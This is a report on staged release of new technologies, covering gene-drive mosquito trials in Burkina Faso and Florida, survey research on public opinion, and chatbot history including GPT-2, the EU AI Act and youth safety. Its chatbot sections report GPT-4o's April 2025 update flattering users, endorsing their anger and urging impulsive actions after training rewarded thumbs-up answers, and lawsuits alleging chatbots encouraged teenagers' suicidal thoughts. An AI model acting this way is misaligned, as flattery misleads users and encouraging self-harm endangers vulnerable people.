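On 1 July 2019 the team released 14,850 male mosquitoes in Bana, all marked with red fluorescent powder. About 6,400 carried the sterility gene, and the rest were their unmodified brothers, included for comparison. For 20 days, researchers netted swarms at dusk and sprayed insecticide inside houses to collect the mosquitoes resting there. They recaptured 527 marked males.

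In *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*, Yao, Millogo and colleagues (2022) found that modified males died sooner and spread less far than their unmodified brothers. About 68 per cent of the modified males survived each day, compared with 84 per cent of the brothers, giving average lifespans of about three and six days. The researchers caught no modified males after day 11 or more than 500 metres from the release point, while a few of the brothers reached a settlement about 1.5 kilometres away. Modified males joined the swarms in which mosquitoes mate, but the team did not measure whether they mated.

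The researchers kept collecting mosquitoes for seven months and tested 1,090 of them. None carried the gene, as one would expect after releasing sterile males. That result alone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about one mosquito in 360 carried the gene. The stronger evidence that the gene had gone was that its carriers could not breed. Monitoring on this scale could easily miss a gene drive only about ten generations from taking over.

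Some of the results would still help with a later gene-drive release. Experiments in large cages had suggested that the modification made males 20 to 30 per cent less fit. In the village, the modified males' daily survival was about 19 per cent lower, so the cage experiments were a fair guide to conditions outside. The team also learned how far males fly, how many live in the village, and how to rear mosquitoes, remove the females and obtain permits.

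But the biggest uncertainties about a gene drive concern what happens over many generations. Mosquitoes may evolve resistance to it, other species may carry on spreading malaria, and the drive may enter countries that never agreed to it. Releasing sterile males cannot answer these questions because they leave no descendants. The second phase could have taught more, because large releases of male-bias mosquitoes might have reduced a local population. Researchers could then have seen what happened to malaria and to other insects while they were still able to stop the releases. Only the self-sustaining spread would have remained untested outdoors.

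### Oxitec in Florida

Trials in the Florida Keys provided evidence about modified mosquitoes that do leave descendants. The trials targeted *Aedes aegypti*, an invasive species that makes up about 4 per cent of the islands' mosquitoes but transmits nearly all the mosquito-borne disease there, including dengue.

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a small trial, which Oxitec and the local mosquito control district planned to hold in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people. In a non-binding referendum that November, voters in Monroe County, which includes the Keys, favoured the trial by 23,218 to 16,912, but Key Haven opposed it by 419 to 224, according to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. The chairman of the district's board told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information and that he expected the board to go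 ahead at another site. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that the board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two.

The releases began in April 2021, from boxes of eggs placed on volunteers' properties on Vaca Key and three other islands. After Key Haven's vote, the organisers had moved the trial rather than cancelling it. This was a reasonable compromise, although the volunteers could not consent on their neighbours' behalf.

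The mosquito had also changed since the vote. The 2016 strain killed offspring of both sexes, but the strain released in 2021 killed only daughters. Milius explained in Science News that the surviving sons pass more of the strain's other genes into the local population. The EPA, which had taken over regulation, reviewed more than 30,000 public comments and found no unreasonable risk to people or the environment. It kept releases away from sewage works and citrus orchards, which may contain tetracycline, an antibiotic that can keep the daughters alive.

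Nearly five million males emerged in the first season. Researchers collected over 22,000 eggs from surrounding traps and hatched them in a laboratory, where carriers of the gene glowed under coloured light. ISAAA's *Oxitec Reports Results of First US Trial of GM Mosquitoes* reports that all the females that inherited the gene died before adulthood. Wilcox's *First US Field Test of GM Mosquitoes Begins in Florida* reports that the gene disappeared after a few generations. This is direct evidence that people can undo a self-limiting release, but it came from Oxitec, which announced the results before publishing its data.

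It is less clear how well the mosquitoes work. In 2023, the third season, the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District (2023) and Oxitec monitored untreated areas for comparison. They say the males can reduce the local population, but the project's *Fact Sheet* gives no figure for Florida, only a reduction of up to 96 per cent in Brazil. Oxitec, now called Flyttr, still needs EPA approval to sell the mosquitoes.

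### The shutdown of August 2025

Target Malaria was ready for its second phase in Burkina Faso by the summer of 2025. The national biosafety agency approved a release on 11 July and the environmental agency on 15 July, according to Target Malaria. An ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male-bias mosquitoes, without a gene drive, near the village of Souroukoudingan.

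A week later the authorities told the team to stop work and sealed its facilities. On 22 August the ministry of higher education and research announced that it had ended the whole project. Scientists destroyed the mosquitoes in their laboratory, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

The announcement gave no reasons, as Patinvoh noted in *Burkina* (2025). T-invariant reports that the government called the experiment a threat to sovereignty and that officials wanted safer alternatives developed locally. On the day of the release, a coalition of campaign groups had demanded that the government suspend the permit and publish the documents behind it. Its spokesman, Ali Tapsoba, objected to relying on eggs from laboratories in London and Italy, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. The coalition also warned that gene drives could wipe out a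 species and have irreversible effects. These arguments applied mainly to the third phase, not to the mosquitoes the team had just released.

### A safeguard, or politics?

On one reading, the safeguards worked. The point of staged release is that somebody can stop it, and the government did so before the irreversible phase, apparently without lasting harm to the environment. It did not need proof of danger to withdraw consent. Burkina Faso had already tried GM cotton, and farmers had gone back to conventional seed after some complained of lower quality and higher costs. It also makes sense to object to the second phase because of where the third would lead, since each completed phase adds money, staff and expectations that make the next one harder to refuse.

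The other reading is that politics overrode the evidence. The ministry that ended the project also supervises the biosafety agency that had approved the release six weeks earlier. Nobody had reported any harm, and the researchers had at most a week of field data, whereas after the 2019 release they recaptured mosquitoes for 20 days and monitored for seven months. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the decision as part of a wider campaign by the military government, which had revoked the licences of 21 foreign or foreign-funded organisations that June and July. AFP also reports disinformation against the project on social media sites linked to the government.

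T-invariant blames a campaign coordinated by Russia, but its evidence is circumstantial. An analyst at a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense told T-invariant that it was reasonable to assume Russian involvement. A French government agency that tracks foreign interference cautioned against overestimating the influence of the main Russian outlet concerned.

The second reading explains the decision better. The staged plan let the government stop the release, as intended, but nothing suggests it did so because of anything it had learned about the mosquitoes. A government that acts this way would halt a safe release as readily as a dangerous one.

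The episode does illustrate a risk of the final phase, though. In July Burkina Faso agreed to a release, and in August it withdrew its agreement. If the mosquitoes had carried a gene drive that had already spread, the country would have had to live with a decision its government no longer supported, and its neighbours might have had to as well.

### The conservation votes and the work since

Two months later, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, adopted its first policy on synthetic biology at its congress in Abu Dhabi. The policy received 88 per cent of the vote, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025). A proposed moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species failed by one vote, according to GMWatch (2025). A later draft of the moratorium motion,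 IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, had offered "precautionary deferment" as a milder alternative.

The margins were so different that many members probably voted for both the policy and the moratorium. Critics called the result a betrayal of precaution. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the policy in its *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) but said it was "not a blanket endorsement". The votes don't bind governments, and neither side could cite experience with a gene drive in the wild.

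Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. The shutdown disrupted related work in Uganda, as Nakkazi reported in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (2025). Research continues there, but Target Malaria has no releases planned. In Tanzania, scientists have made a strain that resists local malaria parasites and could later carry a drive, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes an early study meant to inform larger ones.

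Reported malaria cases in Burkina Faso fell by 32 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026). A small release in one village cannot explain a national fall. The figures show that existing methods can still achieve a good deal, which makes waiting for gene drives less harmful, but millions of people still catch malaria each year.

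Think Global Health recommends that African-led groups independent of the developers run any future gene-drive trials, with approval from national authorities and rules for stopping the trials published in advance. A government could still end a trial for political reasons, but published rules would make this easier to detect. Independent trials would also address a weakness of the trials in Burkina Faso and Florida, which the mosquitoes' developers helped to run and report.

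## What exposure does to public opinion: experiments and surveys

The government of Burkina Faso stopped the mosquito project without citing any new evidence about the mosquitoes. The public can also turn for or against a technology for reasons that have little to do with its record. Advocates of early release expect people to judge a technology better once they have lived with it, but experience could also split them along political lines or stop them worrying. Experiments and repeated surveys help show which of these happens, although most of the experiments only gave people something to read.

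### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

In the mid-2000s, the few Americans who knew much about nanotechnology mostly liked it. Some researchers inferred that others would come to like it too as they learned more. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, suspected that learning more would instead divide people, because they tend to accept claims about risk that suit their values and social group. He calls this tendency cultural cognition.

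In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested both predictions in an online survey of 1,862 American adults in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, and whether the difference would be slight or large.

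Kahan and colleagues measured values with 30 survey items on two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. They expected people who favour both hierarchy and individualism to play down technological risks, because such risks can justify restraints on business. They expected people who favour equality and community to take the risks more seriously, because such people already distrust industry.

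| Average answer, from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater) | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average hardly differed between the two conditions, but the gap between the cultural groups did. Hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians among people who read only the definition, but 0.24 points more favourable among those who read the paragraphs. This shift of 0.32 points is about a tenth of the length of the scale, and a poll reporting only the overall average would not have shown it.

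The size of this swing is very uncertain. If a quarter of the sample belonged to each combination of values, and answers varied by about 0.9 points, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the swing. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. The experiment is reasonable evidence that balanced information can divide people, but poor evidence of how much it divides them.

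The study's explanation of why knowledgeable people liked nanotechnology is more convincing. Among those who read only the definition, 81 per cent of people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, which knowing about nanoparticles is unlikely to explain. Men, better educated people and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan explained that people enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do. The same self-selection affects any poll that compares the users of a product with people who have avoided it.

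### Did Americans divide over nanotechnology?

Surveys from the period show a mildly favourable and largely undecided public. Harthorn (2018) summarises a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one, but 44 per cent were unsure. Harthorn describes acceptance as stable over time but conditional. With so many people undecided, a scandal or a campaign could still have changed opinion considerably.

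National data showed little sign of the political division that the experiment had suggested. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to study views on six scientific subjects. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about stem cell research and human evolution, and the gap was wider among people with more education. Political views made no clear difference to opinions on nanotechnology or GM food. People who knew more about nanotechnology were no more divided about it along political or religious lines than people who knew less, although more religious people viewed it less favourably overall.

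These results don't directly contradict the experiment, because the General Social Survey recorded politics and religion but not the values that Kahan and colleagues measured. But they suggest that information alone was not enough to turn nanotechnology into a political dispute. Kahan and colleagues had written that polarization was a danger but not inevitable.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock disputes the broader theory. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he concludes that information rarely if ever moves people away from the position it supports. In one experiment, described in a draft of the book (Coppock 2019), people read a newspaper article by a Republican senator calling for a flat income tax. Democrats were much less favourable to the tax than Republicans at the start, but both groups moved towards it by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. In *Does Counter-attitudinal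 Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backlash in three large experiments, even under conditions that should have encouraged it.

Both sets of findings could be right. The tax article argued for one position, whereas Kahan's participants read one paragraph in favour of nanotechnology and another against. Each group may have found a different paragraph more persuasive, so their views could have diverged without either group rejecting what it read. Participants in *GM Nation?*, Britain's debate on GM crops, also became more worried about the risks and more hopeful about some benefits at the same time.

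The effects of reading such material may not last either. Coppock estimates that only a third to a half of a typical effect remains after ten days, and Kahan's participants answered right after reading. A person who uses a product every day keeps getting new information about it, so studies of a single reading are a poor guide to the effects of long exposure.

### Two vaccines, two routes

Kahan's best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is a comparison of two vaccines in the United States. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer. There was little argument when most states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school. When the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it too, and nearly all refused.

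In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Kahan blamed the dispute over the HPV vaccine on the way it was introduced. In *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (2017), Kahan and Landrum traced the dispute to several decisions by Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration for fast-track approval, which required it to show that the vaccine met a serious medical need. At the time, it could show this only for women, who get cervical cancer. The vaccine therefore reached the public as an injection for girls of 11 and 12 against a sexually transmitted infection. Newspapers and magazines soon asked whether it would encourage promiscuity.

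Merck then paid for a campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. The company worked through Women in Government, an organisation that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights. It also donated to the election campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. Reporters uncovered the payments, the Texas legislature overturned Perry's order before any girl had been vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign for school requirements.

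The hepatitis B vaccine had been introduced with less publicity. State health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require, under long-standing powers from legislatures, so no politician had to vote on the hepatitis B requirement. Parents mostly heard about the vaccine from their children's doctors. Even at the height of the HPV dispute, more than 90 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine, so Americans had not turned against vaccines for sexually transmitted infections in general.

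Kahan and Landrum think Merck could have avoided much of the trouble by waiting. The Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine for boys in 2009, and some religious groups had promised not to oppose it if states did not make it compulsory. But Merck had a reason to hurry, because GlaxoSmithKline was preparing a competing vaccine. If Kahan and Landrum are right, releasing the vaccine quickly made the public worse at learning about it.

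The comparison suggests that the route caused the dispute but does not prove it, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. People can catch hepatitis B from blood or from their mothers at birth, so doctors could recommend the vaccine without discussing sex. The hepatitis B vaccine was also much more familiar, because doctors had been giving it for years by the time states required it for older children. The United States licensed the first version in 1981, not in the late 1990s as Kahan and Landrum state, and recommended vaccinating all infants in 1991. American politics had also become more partisan by 2006.

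Britain's experience gives the argument some support. From 2008, British schools offered an HPV vaccine only to girls, without making it compulsory, and about 80 per cent of them took the full course in the first year. Offering it only to girls was not enough to cause a revolt, although Britain also differs from the United States in having a national health service and less religious politics. In the United States, about three quarters of teenagers had received at least one dose by 2023, although most states still did not require it. The early dispute slowed vaccination but did not permanently settle parents' opinions.

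Experiments can test part of Kahan's explanation more directly by changing who appears to support a vaccine and keeping everything else the same. Kahan and Landrum report that balanced information about the HPV vaccine pushed people with different values further apart, but they agreed more when they shared an impression of what health experts thought. In a later experiment by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, people showed signs of dividing over childhood vaccines after reading a message that linked doubts about vaccines to hostility to science.

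The largest tests come from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 responses from American adults. In October 2020, telling people that Donald Trump endorsed a vaccine made Republicans more willing to get it and Democrats less willing. By April 2021, endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing to get vaccinated. Plain information about the virus and the vaccines either had little effect or moved both parties in the same direction by similar amounts.

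These experiments measured what people said they thought or intended to do, and several of the later ones included only unvaccinated people. Still, they support a narrower version of Kahan's argument, which is that people divide most readily when they associate a product with a political opponent. In the spring of 2020, 89 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By the autumn, supporters of the two parties disagreed sharply over measures such as travel restrictions, even though both groups had lived through the same pandemic.

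### What happened when Vermont labelled GM food

Most Americans had been eating GM ingredients without knowing it, so a label gave them their first chance to connect the technology with a particular food. Vermont's labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016. A federal law overrode it within weeks, but many companies kept the labels for months. Opponents of labelling had predicted that shoppers would read the labels as warnings.

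In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the United States before and after the labels appeared, using 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the other states from the change in Vermont, so that a national shift in opinion isn't mistaken for an effect of the labels.

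Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline result was a 19 per cent fall in opposition to GM food in Vermont after labelling. The labels evidently did not cause the alarm that opponents of labelling had predicted, but the size of the fall depends heavily on how it is calculated. The simplest comparison gives a fall of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7 per cent of the level expected without labels. The 19 per cent figure assumes that Vermont and the other states would have continued on their own earlier trends. That assumption gives a fall of 0.59 points, which Kolodinsky and Lusk divided by the predicted level after labelling. Dividing by the level expected without labels gives 16 per cent.

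The survey averages give another reason for caution. Higher numbers mean more opposition in Vermont and more concern elsewhere.

| | March 2014 | March 2015 | March 2016 | November 2016 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.74 | 3.78 | 4.01 | 3.47 | 3.72 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.19 | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.36 | 3.19 |

Opposition in Vermont peaked shortly before the law took effect, dropped once the labels were in the shops, and by March 2017 had almost returned to its level of three years earlier. The labels may have reassured people for a few months. The political argument over labelling may also have raised opposition temporarily, which then fell when the argument ended.

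The two samples also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM organisms in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Subtracting one change from the other removes any constant difference between the questions, but it can't correct for the same news shifting answers to one question more than the other. Excluding the five states nearest Vermont, where some shoppers might also have seen the labels, made little difference to the result.

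Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels gave shoppers a sense of control, since people tend to find an ingredient less threatening when they can avoid it. This is plausible and fits the British shoppers who accepted a clearly labelled GM tomato paste but objected to soya they could not avoid. But the surveys did not measure control. Lusk gave another explanation to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that people who saw the label on a brand they trusted might conclude that the ingredients were acceptable. It is unclear how many Vermonters had noticed the labels, because they were no more likely to report seeing information about GM food after the labels appeared than before.

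### Concern about GM food where people rarely see it

European surveys help test the idea that familiarity reduces concern, because European shops sell very little food with a GM label. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey for the European Union, 66 per cent of people said they were worried about GM organisms in food or drink. In the 2019 survey, 27 per cent named GM ingredients as a concern. Taken at face value, concern fell by more than half among people who had hardly encountered the product.

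Most of that apparent fall probably comes from a change in the question. In 2010 interviewers asked how worried people were about each risk in turn, while in 2019 they asked people to pick their main concerns from a list. The figure for pesticide residues also dropped, from 72 to 39 per cent, although Europeans are unlikely to have become so much less worried about pesticides.

Comparing the two risks within each survey is safer. Worry about GM food was almost as common as worry about pesticides in 2010, but only about 70 per cent as common in 2019, so GM food does seem to have become a lower priority. Exposure to labelled GM food is an unlikely cause, because there was so little of it. The dispute had been in the news less often, and other worries may have taken its place.

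In the United States, by contrast, exposure was wide and concern was rising. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans who thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 49 per cent in 2018. No one discovered in those two years that GM food was making people ill. The results from the two continents make it hard to believe that exposure alone calms people. They fit better with the idea that opinion follows public argument, although a few surveys can't settle the matter.

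### AI from 2021 to 2025

People who use a chatbot know they are using AI, so surveys about AI come closer to testing the effect of exposure. Pew has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Share of American adults | November 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 | August 2024 | June 2025 |
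|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

Concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Personal experience can't explain much of the jump, because only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023. Many more had heard about it, often through news reports of scientists and company executives warning of serious danger. By early 2025, 34 per cent had used it, yet concern had barely changed. If using a chatbot strongly reduced people's concern, overall concern should have fallen as the number of users nearly doubled, unless bad news was alarming other people at the same rate.

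Gallup and Bentley University asked a different question and found a more favourable trend. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Most of the shift was towards the view that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. The two sets of results are compatible, because people can be uneasy about where AI is going and still conclude that it has done less damage so far than they expected.

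The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed people across Britain in the winter of 2022–23 and again in late 2024. By the second survey, 40 per cent had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. People saw about as much benefit as before in the uses of AI that both surveys covered, but were more concerned about them. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 per cent. In the second survey, two thirds said they had encountered some kind of harm from AI, such as false information or a deepfake, at least a few times.

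Habituation does not easily explain the British results, since concern rose as AI became familiar. The results fit the first step of learning better, because many people had noticed harms and wanted rules. But reports of harm depend partly on what people recognise as AI, and someone who has read about deepfakes may start to suspect that genuine videos are fake. The fall in Gallup's figure could reflect either habituation or learning.

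Republicans' and Democrats' levels of concern about AI converged between 2021 and 2025. In 2021, 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited. In 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. Most people in both parties also supported regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults (88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans) wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

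The parties differed more on whom they trusted. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans but 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress at the time, so these answers may have had more to do with the government than with AI. The vaccine experiments suggest that this gap in trust could begin to polarize opinion on AI if voters came to associate a particular AI rule with one party's leaders.

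### Telling habituation from justified reassurance

Concern can fall because of habituation or because reassurance is justified. To tell which, a researcher has to know whether the harm has become less common and whether people have become better at recognising it.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A new user is suspicious and checks 50 of them, including 12 of the wrong ones. A year later the same user checks only 25. If these include 17 of the wrong answers, the user has learned which kinds of answer to distrust, and has good reason to be less suspicious overall. If they include only 6, the user is checking little better than at random and missing more errors than before. In both cases the user checks half as often and would probably tell a pollster that they feel more comfortable with the chatbot.

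Researchers can run this test by planting known errors and comparing experienced users with new ones. They should randomly assign people to use the product or wait, because people who choose to use AI early probably differ from others, as the early enthusiasts for nanotechnology did. They should also repeat the test after each new version, because a user who learned to spot an old chatbot's clumsy mistakes may trust a newer one too much when its mistakes are rarer and more convincing.

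Surveys can help distinguish learning from habituation. If people are learning, concern should fall most for uses that have proved safe and stay high for those that have caused harm, whereas habituation should reduce concern about any familiar use, regardless of its record. British respondents see much more benefit in AI that helps to assess cancer risk than in driverless cars. But that reflects learning only if their ranking matches the actual risks, and for many uses of AI nobody has measured the rate of harm. For those uses, a fall in concern could be false reassurance, as it was for the planner with poor monitoring in the worked example.

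The public can be well informed about a technology's risks without institutions having learned from them. Public opinion can raise the response probability, r, by giving politicians or companies a reason to act, as it did when French confectioners dropped titanium dioxide before the law required it. But British ministers approved GM maize knowing that the public was likely to object, and American regulators tightened their policy after StarLink without waiting for national opinion to change. Majority support for "rules" also doesn't settle which uses the rules should cover, who should enforce them or what a company must do when it finds a fault. Legislators and regulators have to decide those things before public concern can protect anyone.

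## Chatbots since 2019: which harms changed products and laws

A company can change a chatbot for all its users in an afternoon, but a seed company cannot change a crop that farmers have already planted. If early release teaches society anything, the lessons should change products sooner in AI than they did in farming, though laws may take just as long to change.

### GPT-2, released in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a person types. It held back the full version at first because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages that year, starting with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*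 (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

Many academics who studied language software were unimpressed by GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 between releases. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Cornell team also gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury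 Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but warned that this was not enough to rely on. If one article in 100 is machine-written, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing, then out of 10,000 articles it correctly flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 written by people. About five flags in six are therefore wrong. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, and at 99.9 per cent about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

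By November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know about every threat. Delaying the full GPT-2 model also offered less protection by then, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated it, and other developers had released larger models before OpenAI finished. OpenAI kept to its plan mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

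OpenAI paused between releases of GPT-2 and worked with outside researchers, but it chose those researchers itself and never published what finding would have made it stop. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing access after reporting an unflattering result.

The warning about detection proved correct, but it did not prepare schools for ChatGPT three years later. Many schools used detection software in 2023, and some accused innocent pupils. OpenAI withdrew its own new detector that July because it was too inaccurate.

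### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and put the strictest rules on the riskiest uses. A model that can write essays, computer code and medical advice has no single intended use, so the draft largely failed to cover it. EU governments had started to fill this gap during 2022, before ChatGPT made it much harder to ignore. Their joint position, adopted six days after ChatGPT appeared, already had a section on general-purpose AI.

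In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models to its draft of the AI Act. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise of December 2023 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

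These duties applied from August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 and was about to release GPT-5 when the duties took effect. Italy's data protection authority acted sooner by using an older EU privacy law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service in Italy at the end of April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

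The Act's rules on high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed to apply the rules to most of these uses from December 2027, and to AI built into products such as machinery from August 2028. The dates for the general-purpose chapter did not change.

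### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

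OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

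The likely cause was similar. OpenAI had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Trials that measure whether people like a model will miss faults that they enjoy, such as flattery.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and said it would announce even minor updates. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. The measurement is the company's own, but this is the most complete example of learning from a released chatbot. It supports OpenAI's argument that some faults appear only in use, but it is weaker support for the release itself, because the company could have caught this fault by listening to its testers. *Discovering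 unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), by the OpenAI researcher Sheahan, describes a way to find faults that appear in use by looking at how users respond.

Some users had also become so attached to GPT-4o that it was awkward to withdraw less than 15 months after its release. When GPT-5 replaced it, they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

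### Young users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with one of them. The company announced new safeguards the day she sued. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death that April, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. He died two weeks before the flattering update to GPT-4o, so reversing it could not have removed the behaviour his parents complained of.

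OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the second lawsuit. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the parent knows that the teenager uses ChatGPT and the teenager agrees to the link. Character.AI went further and stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025.

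California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. The day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

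That month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from its updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. ChatGPT's answers improved by this measure, but nobody has shown that fewer young people came to harm.

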